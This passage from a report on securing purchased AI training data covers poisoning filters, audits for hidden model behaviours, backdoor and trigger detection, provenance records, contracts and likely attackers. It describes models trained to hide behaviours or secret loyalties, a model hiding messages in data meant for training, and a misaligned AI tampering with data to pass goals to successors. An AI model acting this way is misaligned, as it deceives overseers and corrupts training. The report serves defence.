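to the variance in that direction, where ordinary examples contribute 1. With 250 bad answers in a million, *d* has to be about 63 before the poison contributes as much variance as the ordinary answers. If the company filters the vendor's 10,000 answers separately, *d* needs to be only 6.4. Filtering each delivery separately therefore helps much more here than it does with human reading, because a computer can easily repeat the work for 100 vendors.

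The customer decides how many examples a spectral filter removes, and that number largely determines how many false alarms there are. If the filter removes 1% of a million answers to get rid of 250 poisoned ones, at least 9,750 of the discarded answers are good. The choice of representation also matters, as it did for Dey and Islam's wrong picture labels.

Draganov and colleagues also built a poisoned dataset that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, except that one filter, trained on examples of the poison itself, stopped one of four versions. The dataset's answers were short, and the planted behaviour was a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. A buyer can't treat a clean filter result as proof of clean data, but filters still force attackers to avoid cruder methods.

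An attacker who knows how a company's filter works can practice getting poisoned data past it. For this reason, Forethought's research agenda *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that companies may need to restrict access to details of their filters and audits.

### Questioning the trained model

Poison that no filter can detect in the data may still show in the model's answers. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models simple questions about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every test. It also falsely flagged a problem in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on models that showed the planted attitude only when a trigger was present.

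*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. One behaviour would directly concern anyone who buys synthetic data, because the model hid messages in its output only when that output appeared to be meant as training data.

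An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this rate to 58%. It used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

Some models were much harder to audit than others. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and then had stronger training against confessing. A vendor's example answers are demonstrations, so a chatbot poisoned through them may be closer to the hardest group. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Every model in the collection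 had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a clean model.

One behaviour resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, which suggested a trigger to test. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

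People have done better on a single case, a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three of the teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents later solved the same exercise in 13% of attempts, or 42% when a program pooled the findings of many agents. The human teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than a customer checking a routine delivery.

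### Searching for a trigger

Questioning a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless somebody happens to use the trigger. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works well on small models, but is less accurate on larger ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the programme's most successful method.

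TrojAI scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. In a test on language models, the detectors from the top four teams scored 100%. But the only poisoned models in this test were ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about 50%.

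Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and detectors in an earlier test on question-answering models lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors. The result still matters for purchased data, because an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

The programme also found that clean models often learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look like backdoors to a detector. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed, and they list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that need more work. The programme did not cover searching training data for poisoned records.

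A newer scanner from Microsoft relies on models' tendency to memorize their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text under 510 different settings for how it picks words. The model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring pieces of text and tries each one in front of ordinary questions.

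It looks for three signs that a piece of text is a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the replies change, and the replies become more predictable. Predictability is measurable as entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible next word. If 16 words are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If the trigger makes one word certain, it falls to zero.

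The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed reply, and five of six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It often works without the exact trigger, because part of a trigger, or something similar, may also activate the backdoor. On backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

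The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger fixed replies and needs the model's files, which a developer checking its own model would have. The scanner also depends on memorization, but in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

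In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They point out that ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a user asks for Spanish. Microsoft's results don't contradict this, because a model that repeats one fixed reply to every question is suspicious whatever the attacker's purpose. A trigger that makes the cooking assistant slip a brand of butter into an otherwise normal recipe would produce much weaker signs.

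Finding the trigger is hard even when the attacker's aim is known. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods of working out the trigger from the model itself. The best recovered it 42% of the time, and the other two never did. Those two found other text that also made the model give harmful replies, so they could show that a model was unsafe but not which trigger had been planted.

These researchers assumed that the defender has no access to the training data. But a customer that keeps its vendors' files can search them for any suspicious phrase a scan turns up and find out which vendor supplied it.

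### Comparing the model before and after

A customer can also compare its model with a copy from before it trained on the vendor's data, by giving both the same 1,000 requests for recipes. If one brand of butter appears in 2% of the old answers and 5% of the new ones, the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the customer will only find this if somebody thinks to count butter brands, and a backdoor will make no difference to the answers if none of the requests contains its trigger.

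Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning may show where to look. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent that made this comparison identified the subject of the training data significantly better than agents that could only question the model. If a customer had ordered answers about sauces and the comparison pointed to a dairy company, the customer would know what to investigate. However, the models in that work had trained on narrow subjects, which leaves clear traces that a large mixture of purchased data may not leave.

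Haselhorst and colleagues designed a comparison for cases where the earlier version is missing. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. For any new prompt *x*, they then calculate

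*s*(*x*) = Σ |*h*_copy(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)|,

where *h* is the list of numbers that describes a model's activity in one layer, and the sum runs over all the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The method ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this score. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups all come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Prompts that resembled the trigger also ranked high, so a reader could guess the trigger from the top of the list. But the researchers had included some groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts, and a collection may contain nothing close to an invented village.

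Another technique monitors the model's internal activity during use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector, or probe, built from the difference between a model's activity when it answers yes and when it answers no to a question about whether it is helpful. When a prompt that triggered a backdoor was compared with one that didn't, the probe scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

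TrojAI's probes did almost as well when the planted reply came straight after the trigger in training, but scored 86.5% on average when the reply could come anywhere later. Their builders also needed examples of triggered prompts, which a real customer would not have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response. Switching off such a feature may therefore leave the backdoor working. A probe can detect when an attacker uses the trigger, but it can't show before training that a supplier's data is clean.

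### What only a buyer can do

A buyer knows which records came from which vendor, so it can train a small model on each vendor's delivery alone and compare the results. A planted bias is much stronger in such a model because the poisoned records make up a larger share of its training data. Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 answers, and 2,000 of them praise a brand. Those 2,000 are 20% of the delivery but only 0.2% of a full training set of a million answers. A model trained only on that delivery should praise the brand far more often than models trained on other vendors' work.

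*Phantom Transfer* comes close to testing this idea, because each model in its main experiments trained on a single, wholly poisoned dataset. Asking the models direct questions then revealed an attitude that the filters had missed. But a real vendor's delivery would probably be mostly clean, and the buyer would have to tolerate false alarms or repeat the questions with several clean models.

Small models may also fail to learn the planted behaviour. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack worked for a larger share of subjects in a 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones, and Hu and colleagues' results with a natural trigger suggest the same pattern. The small model should also come from the same family as the one the buyer plans to train, because some hidden traits pass only between related models. Even if the small model learns a backdoor, the buyer still has to find the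 trigger.

Ordering the same judgments from two vendors can reveal a subject on which they disagree unusually often. Duplicating every item doubles the cost, but duplicating only a random 5% loses much of the benefit. In the earlier example, full duplication would show that the reversed judgments about butter raised the number of disagreements from about 100 to 200, too many to be chance. A 5% sample would contain about 20 of the 400 butter pairs, with about ten disagreements instead of five. Honest annotators would disagree on ten or more of 20 pairs about 1.4% of the time, so a buyer that checked 100 subjects of this size would expect one or two such results by chance. These calculations, which have not been tested in a trial with real vendors, suggest that duplicating all the work on a few sensitive subjects is better than duplicating a little of everything.

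There is no simple way to calculate how often two vendors' example answers disagree, but a buyer could train a small model on each vendor's version of the order and give both models the same questions. Any difference in the models' answers might come from the vendors' house styles, so it would be a reason to read the data, not proof of poisoning.

Limiting each vendor's share of the training data helps only if poison has less effect when it makes up a smaller percentage of that data, which researchers have tested with artificial datasets. A limit does little against backdoors that need only a fixed number of poisoned examples, but Draganov and colleagues found that the percentage mattered for the attitude they planted. A buyer that takes 1% of its data from each of 100 vendors would therefore greatly dilute that kind of poison, provided the vendors don't share workers or a source of synthetic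 text.

The limit can make the other checks harder, because dilution weakens a planted attitude in the finished model but also makes it harder to notice there. The buyer should therefore examine each delivery before mixing it with the rest, and has to keep a separate, unaltered copy afterwards. Forethought similarly recommends a tamper-proof record of all training data, so that auditors who suspect a finished model can go back to the data that shaped it.

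## Provenance records, contracts and official standards

A buyer that keeps a copy of every delivery also needs to know that the copy matches what the vendor sent. Provenance is a record of where data came from and who handled or changed it. Cryptography can make such a record very hard to forge, but the people who sign it can still enter false information.

### Hashes, signatures and custody records

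A hash is a number that a program calculates from a file. One common type is always 256 bits long, whatever the file's size, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Finding an altered file with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77. So if the vendor and the customer calculate the same hash, they have the same file. The customer should get the vendor's hash by a separate route, because an intruder who can change the file can also replace a hash stored beside it.

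A digital signature, like the one on SolarWinds' updates, ties the hash to the vendor. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check doesn't show who used the secret key or what happened to the data before signing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that checking a hash or signature "only verifies integrity against the source".

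A signed chain of custody covers more of the data's journey. Everyone who handles a record adds a signed entry that describes what they did. The entry's hash is

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *d*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

where H is the hash function, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, *d*ₙ is the data after this step and *a*ₙ is the description. Each hash depends on the one before, so nobody can rewrite the second entry without changing every later hash. The buyer learns who signed for each change and in what order, but still has to believe the descriptions.

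### A dishonest answer with valid signatures

Suppose one annotator writes 50 of the cooking-assistant company's 10,000 answers and recommends the same brand of butter in all of them. The annotator signs each answer when submitting it, a reviewer finds the recipes sound and signs an approval, and the vendor merges the answers into a file and signs the file. When the company recalculates the hashes and checks all the signatures, every check succeeds, because the annotator wrote those answers and nobody has changed them since.

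Now suppose an intruder breaks into the server the company downloads the file from and rewrites 300 other answers. The file's hash no longer matches the one the vendor signed, so the company rejects the delivery. If the vendor also signed a list with a separate hash for each answer, the company can identify the 300 altered ones. At 32 bytes per hash, the list would take up 320 kilobytes.

If an intruder rewrites annotators' answers before the vendor signs the file, the vendor's signature will still be valid, as it was at SolarWinds. But the rewritten answers won't match the annotators' signatures, which is the main reason to start the chain of signatures with the annotator instead of the finished file. This check works only if the vendor doesn't keep the annotators' secret keys on the system the intruder has entered.

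| What happened | Check of the vendor's signature | Check of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changed the file after the vendor signed it | Fails | Fails |
| An intruder changed an answer after its author signed it, but before the vendor signed the file | Succeeds | Fails |
| An outsider edited the annotators' guide | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A reviewer rejected every answer that mentioned margarine | Succeeds | Succeeds |
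| Somebody else wrote the answers through a rented account | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The annotator wrote dishonest answers | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Vendors could make tampering with the guide visible by recording, with each judgment, a hash of the guide the annotator saw. If an outsider changed the wording for a week and then restored it, that week's judgments would carry a different hash. Vendors could also number every submission and keep the rejected ones, so a customer could count how many of them mentioned margarine.

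Vendors have no established way to prove their data's provenance to customers. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) advise developers to scrutinize data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI more closely, and list auditable custody records among the methods that need more research.

### Bills of materials for data

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and where they came from. In March 2026, a company with complete lists could have looked up which of its products contained LiteLLM. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that such lists should also cover AI models and the data behind them. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) reports that SPDX and CycloneDX, the two formats companies most often use to exchange the lists, now have fields for datasets, models and their origins.

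In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, published a list of "minimum elements" for AI systems. The ten elements that describe datasets include a hash, the organizations that contributed data, how they collected it, and the labelling steps and software.

This is less detail than a buyer of annotated data needs. A vendor could name its subcontractors among the contributing organizations, but no field specifically requires this. There is also no field for individual annotators, checks on their identities, or whether the reviewer was independent of the writer. The cooking company's vendor could therefore complete the whole dataset section truthfully without revealing that one person wrote all 50 butter recipes.

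The G7 list covers teacher models somewhat better. For synthetic data, it includes the methods the supplier used to create the data, and a separate field on a finished model's ancestry includes any models used for distillation. A careful supplier would name the teacher there, but neither field specifically includes the teacher's exact version, its system prompt or the reseller that delivered its answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each sample, as a precaution against subliminal learning.

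Friedman and Leiserson call practical use of these lists "nascent", although several companies sell tools for producing them and more than one major contractor claims to keep them internally. None of this shows that annotation vendors include such lists with the data they deliver.

Friedman and Leiserson also criticize the G7 list because its "minimum" elements are explicitly not mandatory and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for any two companies to fill in the same way. AI systems have no baseline that both buyers and sellers accept, whereas ordinary software has had an agreed American one since 2021. In July 2026, a large group of national agencies published a newer software baseline, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

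### What official texts ask of buyers

The most detailed official advice on securing training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers post-training data, including human feedback. The agencies recommend signing the original data and say that later revisions "should be signed by the person who made the change". They also recommend an append-only record, which people can add to but not rewrite. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and to stop if the check fails.

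The agencies write that data buyers "should strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that a provider's systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a vendor that has never looked for poisoned data can sign the certificate truthfully.

The advice is not binding. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Their examples of outside data are public collections such as Wikipedia, and they don't single out annotation firms. But they define data consumers as technical staff who use data they "did not produce or annotate", which fits an engineer at a company that buys labels.

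One of their recommendations is to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean ones, but Souly and colleagues' results later that year showed that this does little against a backdoor.

Official catalogues of attacks deal more directly with annotation firms. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on data that mentions outside labelling services. MITRE rates the entry "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in practice. But the entry also covers public datasets and cites no case at a labelling service, so the rating is not evidence that an attack has happened at one.

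In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) lists control over labels among an attacker's possible capabilities and notes that flipping labels is effective for attackers who have it. After cleaning a dataset, developers may protect it with "provenance and integrity attestation". The order matters because attesting to a dataset before cleaning it would preserve any poison it contains. The taxonomy is a reference work and imposes no duties on buyers or vendors.

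The Australian guidance, updated in March 2026, is the most useful of these texts for a purchasing department. It tells organizations that develop or deploy AI to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, require a bill of materials for AI, and quarantine outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it. It too is advice, and it leaves each organization to decide which measures to adopt first.

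The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main rules on training data apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would not normally cover a cooking assistant. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage where their data comes from and how it is prepared, including annotation and labelling. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Friedman and Leiserson point out that Annex IV requires documentation of training data and its provenance, though not a bill of materials as such.

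These duties fall on the provider, but Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and outside firms that supply components or services for a high-risk system. Those firms may well include annotation firms. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

Six large AI companies have made voluntary commitments under a September 2026 White House accord. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It is too early to say whether those standards will cover data suppliers.

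### What a contract can add

A buyer can make most of this advice binding by writing it into a contract. The Australian agencies recommend settling security requirements early and including audit rights.

Security terms are easiest to enforce when they are specific. A promise of "reasonable security" is open to dispute after a breach. A customer can instead require that annotators sign their submissions, that the vendor store signed answers where its ordinary staff cannot overwrite them, and that nobody edit the annotation guide without the customer's signature. The last requirement would have helped the companies whose project documents Scale AI left open to editing.

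Audit rights let a customer test assumptions that it can't confirm from the finished file. For example, the customer could choose accounts at random and ask for a short video call with each worker during a shift. If 5% of the accounts are rented, 59 calls give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The customer should tell the vendor which accounts it has chosen only shortly before the calls, so that the account owners don't have time to return and take the calls themselves.

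Buyers can limit subcontracting so that they rely less on every firm applying the promised checks. The Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, lists who creates, processes and distributes AI data among the things to check, a much wider group than those who sell it. A contract can require the vendor to name every recruiter and labelling firm and to hold each of them to the same terms, but it can't bind a worker who uses a rented account.

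Breach notice has to be quick enough to stop a training run. The Australian agencies want suppliers to report incidents "upon discovery". Two weeks after the second break-in at Fireworks, Notion learned that its customers' data might be affected, and a developer could train on a corrupted delivery in that time. The notice clause also needs to cover altered data. Laws on breach notice mainly protect personal data, and a rewritten recipe usually contains none. A strict contract would require the vendor to tell the developer when it has found tampering or can't rule it out.

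Liability terms may protect the company least. Suppose the company pays $500,000 for its 10,000 answers, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to that amount. If the company has to repeat a training run that cost $5 million, it bears 90% of the loss. It also has to prove that this vendor's answers caused the bad behaviour, which is hard when the model was trained on data from a hundred vendors. The signed delivery helps, because the vendor can't deny having supplied those answers. But a small vendor may be unable to pay, and a person behind a rented account may be impossible to find.

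### The cost of keeping records

The usual objection to these measures is that they are slow and expensive. They need few computing resources, since separate hashes for a million answers take up only 32 megabytes. The expense and delay come from giving thousands of temporary workers their own keys, replacing lost keys, and making engineers wait for a second person to approve each change. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", and they want research into less disruptive versions. Friedman and Leiserson worry that, without an agreed minimum, companies will spend money collecting details that do little to reduce risk.

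A signed hash of each delivery and a fixed ID number for each annotator would support most investigations. To reduce costs, a buyer could require signatures from every worker and reviewer only for data that trains a model's refusals or its handling of passwords, where a backdoor would do more harm than in data about recipes.

### Workers' privacy and identity checks

A custody record that begins with the annotator also documents that person's work in detail, and may show when they worked, how fast and from where. Some vendors already collect more than that. The noyb complaints about Outlier concern this kind of data. Scale AI's defence is that contributors agree to the collection, which is a weak defence when they can't get the work without agreeing.

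Collecting more identity evidence also gives thieves more to steal. The intruders at Mercor claimed to have taken interview videos and identity documents. People can't change their faces after a breach as they would a password. A vendor could instead check each document once, delete its copy, and keep a signed statement that the check took place. Customers would then have to trust that the vendor made the checks, unless an independent auditor watched a sample of them.

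Customers rarely need workers' names. If each worker has a permanent number, a customer who sees that worker 212 wrote all the answers about one brand of butter can discard that worker's output. The vendor, or an outside party, can keep the list that links numbers to people and open it only for an investigation. This hides the identities of generalists better than those of specialists, because anyone in the field may be able to tell who wrote 300 answers about a rare eye disease under one number.

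Append-only records may conflict with privacy law, which may entitle a worker to have personal data deleted. The American agencies acknowledge that a database may have to drop older material, though for reasons of relevance rather than privacy. A vendor can keep names and documents in a separate store and put only the worker's number in the permanent record. Deleting the entry in the separate store then removes the link to the person and leaves the hashes intact, but nobody can later trace a poisoned answer to the worker who wrote it.

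Some security measures also protect workers' privacy. A signing key can stay on a worker's phone and work only after the phone recognizes the worker's fingerprint or face, which the vendor never receives. Someone who rents out an account could still use the phone to approve the renter's answers, but would have to do so every day. This might deter more renting than recording everyone's screen, and would intrude less on honest workers. No trial of this method at an annotation vendor has been published.

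### Paperwork without inspection

The most serious objection is that suppliers will fill in forms while nobody checks the data. The G7 group itself writes that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" for security and has to be connected to other tools. Those tools mostly look up known software flaws, and there is no public list of known bad annotators.

Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that the practical aim is to know where data came from, how much confidence it deserves and what to do when that confidence proves misplaced, rather than to trust it perfectly. He therefore wants government agencies to require provenance controls while suppliers are creating a dataset, as well as when somebody deploys the model.

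A record of who wrote each answer helps once a buyer has already found something wrong. Suppose 250 of a million answers are poisoned, 50 from each of five annotators. Reading about 12,000 answers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The buyer can then use the record to go straight to the same annotator's other 49, instead of reading nearly all of the million to be sure of finding them.

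But someone still has to read about 12,000 answers to have a good chance of making that first discovery, because it can't be made from the record. A company with a signed certificate from its vendor may decide to read fewer.

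## Who would attack through a data vendor, and whether it would be worth it

How much a buyer should spend on having its data read depends partly on who would want to poison it. A company that makes a cooking assistant may have little to fear beyond careless workers and dishonest food brands. A developer whose model writes software for banks and governments has to consider attackers with more money and patience.

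In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne ranked the likely attackers of leading AI developers. They put states first because of their strategic motives, large budgets and record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, though they expect terrorists to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They think misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, may soon become capable of such attacks. They do not consider criminals top candidates, and they do not rank competitors.

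Their ranking covers every way of tampering with a developer's models, but an attacker who goes through a data vendor faces somewhat different costs and risks.

| Attacker | Motive | Access through a vendor | Cost | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Sabotage, spying or influence | Workers under false identities, a recruited employee or a break-in | Low, since the vendor pays the workers | Sanctions and diplomatic trouble, with prison mainly for local helpers |
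| Vendor employee or annotator | Grievance, ideology or a bribe | Comes with the job | Almost none | Dismissal, perhaps prosecution |
| Competitor | A weaker rival or hidden advertising | A bribed worker, or its own model used as a teacher | Bribes or wages | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| Criminal | Money | Rented accounts or a break-in | Months of work before any income | Prison |
| AI system | A goal acquired in training | Writes or reviews data as its normal task | None | Retraining or withdrawal |

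### States and the North Korean IT workers

North Korea has shown that a state can get its people into foreign companies by having them apply for jobs. According to indictments the US Justice Department announced in June 2025, a group working for the regime used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Accomplices kept the companies' laptops in their homes, known as laptop farms, and attached devices that let the workers operate them from abroad. The scheme brought in more than $5 million, and the American accomplices received about $700,000 of it.

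Some of the workers were also accused of theft or extortion. One allegedly took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Another North Korean used a stolen identity to get a job at an Atlanta blockchain company around December 2020. In March 2022, the indictment says, he rewrote the code of two of the company's smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital currency, and took about $740,000. He is the closest match here to a data poisoner, because he spent more than a year earning his employer's trust and then altered something instead of copying it. SecurityWeek describes another indictment, in St. Louis, over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in six years, partly by threatening to publish employers' stolen source code.

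Prosecutions have not stopped the practice. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the workers in the latest indictment earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, some of them in cybersecurity.

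The people who go to prison are mostly helpers. A judge sentenced two American accomplices to 108 and 92 months, while eight other defendants in their case remained at large, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. North Korea faces measures such as the US Treasury sanctions imposed on October 28, 2026, on people accused of laundering the IT workers' earnings (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

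The charges in the known North Korean cases concern fraud, theft and money laundering, not poisoned training data. But annotation work is probably easier to infiltrate than a software job, because people already rent out verified accounts for a share of the pay. The main reason to doubt that North Korea would use these jobs to poison data is that it wants the wages, which a worker caught doing so would lose. An intelligence agency with a different aim might be willing to give up the income.

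### What a vendor's worker can do without being an insider

Banerjee and Aarne write that attackers can poison post-training data only with insider access, because most of that data comes from private sources. The one exception they allow is that users could give a chatbot's bad answers a thumbs-up, hoping the developer will train on the ratings. They also advise developers to be more suspicious of data from outside suppliers, which makes little sense if only the developer's own staff can poison it.

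Like a developer's own employee, a vendor's worker can write records that the developer will train on, without breaking into anything. But the worker lacks the employee's other advantage, which is that the employee may be able to read the filters, see which batches the developer uses and choose when to add the poison. Katya, who wrote example answers through Mercor, did not even know whose model they were for.

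Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a good filter would do little to hinder someone who poisons the open web. If 250 documents are enough and the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to publish 250,000 documents. Those would make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens in their example. An annotator can't increase output so easily. If the cooking company's filter catches 90% of poisoned answers, an attacker has to submit 1,000 to get 100 through, which is everything that 20 contractors write at 50 answers each.

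Real filters catch some kinds of poison far better than others, so an attacker gains a lot by finding out which kinds get through. An annotator can learn about the vendor's checks from rejected work, but can't see the customer's filters, which run later. However, Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less carefully than web text. If so, a simple attack may succeed without any knowledge of the filters.

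So their claim holds for attacks that need careful tuning or timing, but is too strong for simple ones. The legal deterrent is also weaker than it looks because, to their knowledge, no court has tested whether the main American computer-crime law covers employees who corrupt a model using their legitimate access. Convicting an annotator for giving dishonest opinions about recipes might be even harder.

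### Competitors, criminals and AI systems

A rival developer might like to make another company's model worse, but customers look for general damage when they compare models trained with and without a purchased batch. A butter company has a more practical motive. It wants a cooking assistant to be good and popular, with a slight bias toward its butter. But every poisoned answer would mention its product, so the company would be the first suspect.

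Criminals can usually make money faster in other ways. Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning with ransomware and data theft, and conclude that the returns are too small for the skill required. They consider one scheme in which an attacker makes a financial model favour certain shares and buys them before the model's users do. The attacker would find it hard to predict how far the model's advice would move prices, and regulators watch for unusual trading. An attacker who went through a vendor would also not know when the customer planned to train or release the model.

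Their conclusion is less certain for models that write code. The Atlanta theft shows that a small change to the right program can pay immediately, and a corrupted coding model could make similar changes at many companies. No criminal is known to have tried to corrupt one through its training data.

A misaligned AI system might tamper with training data to pass its goals on to its successor. It might not need to break in, since models already write and grade training data. The threat of prison would not deter it. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 probably lacked the intelligence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but such judgements go out of date quickly.

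### Secret loyalty

States and other powerful attackers might want more from a model than one planted reply. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML 2026 position paper, describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model.

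*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, distinguishes loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. An ordinary backdoor, with one trigger and one fixed reply, is narrow in both respects. A model with the broadest kind of loyalty would look for opportunities to serve its principal in every conversation and work out for itself how best to do so.

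The researchers argue that such control is becoming more valuable as models support military targeting, review software and help build their successors. Public scrutiny and competition can restrain a loyalty only if people know about it. The researchers also cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a classifier that guards a chatbot, the kind of safeguard developers often train on purchased labels.

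They consider the threat "addressable" because a loyalty has to benefit somebody. An auditor can list plausible principals and test whether the model favours each one, whereas the trigger for an ordinary backdoor could be any phrase.

The researchers' example from a deployed product is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The researchers' definition of a secret loyalty requires intent, so Grok 4 illustrates what one might look like but isn't evidence that anyone has planted one.

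### What data alone has instilled

Lamerton and Roger produced the first laboratory examples in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. The assistant encouraged extreme acts that would help one politician in some of these conversations, and refused in others because the circumstances were different or the acts would have helped somebody else.

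The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of suitable new conversations and almost never showed it toward another politician. Auditors who could only chat with the models did not find the loyalty unless they knew the politician's name, and usually failed even then. In January 2026, Forethought had guessed that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. That guess now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

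The amount of data behind the loyalty is more reassuring. Lamerton and Roger used 60,000 conversations, which is six times the cooking company's whole order from one vendor, or the output of 1,200 contractors who write 50 each. An ordinary backdoor, trained in the same way, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. When they diluted the poison with clean data to about 3% of the total, the loyalty survived, but each model still processed poisoned conversations about 48,000 times during training. The loyalty was much less reliable in conversations unlike those in the training data, especially in models trained on the diluted data.

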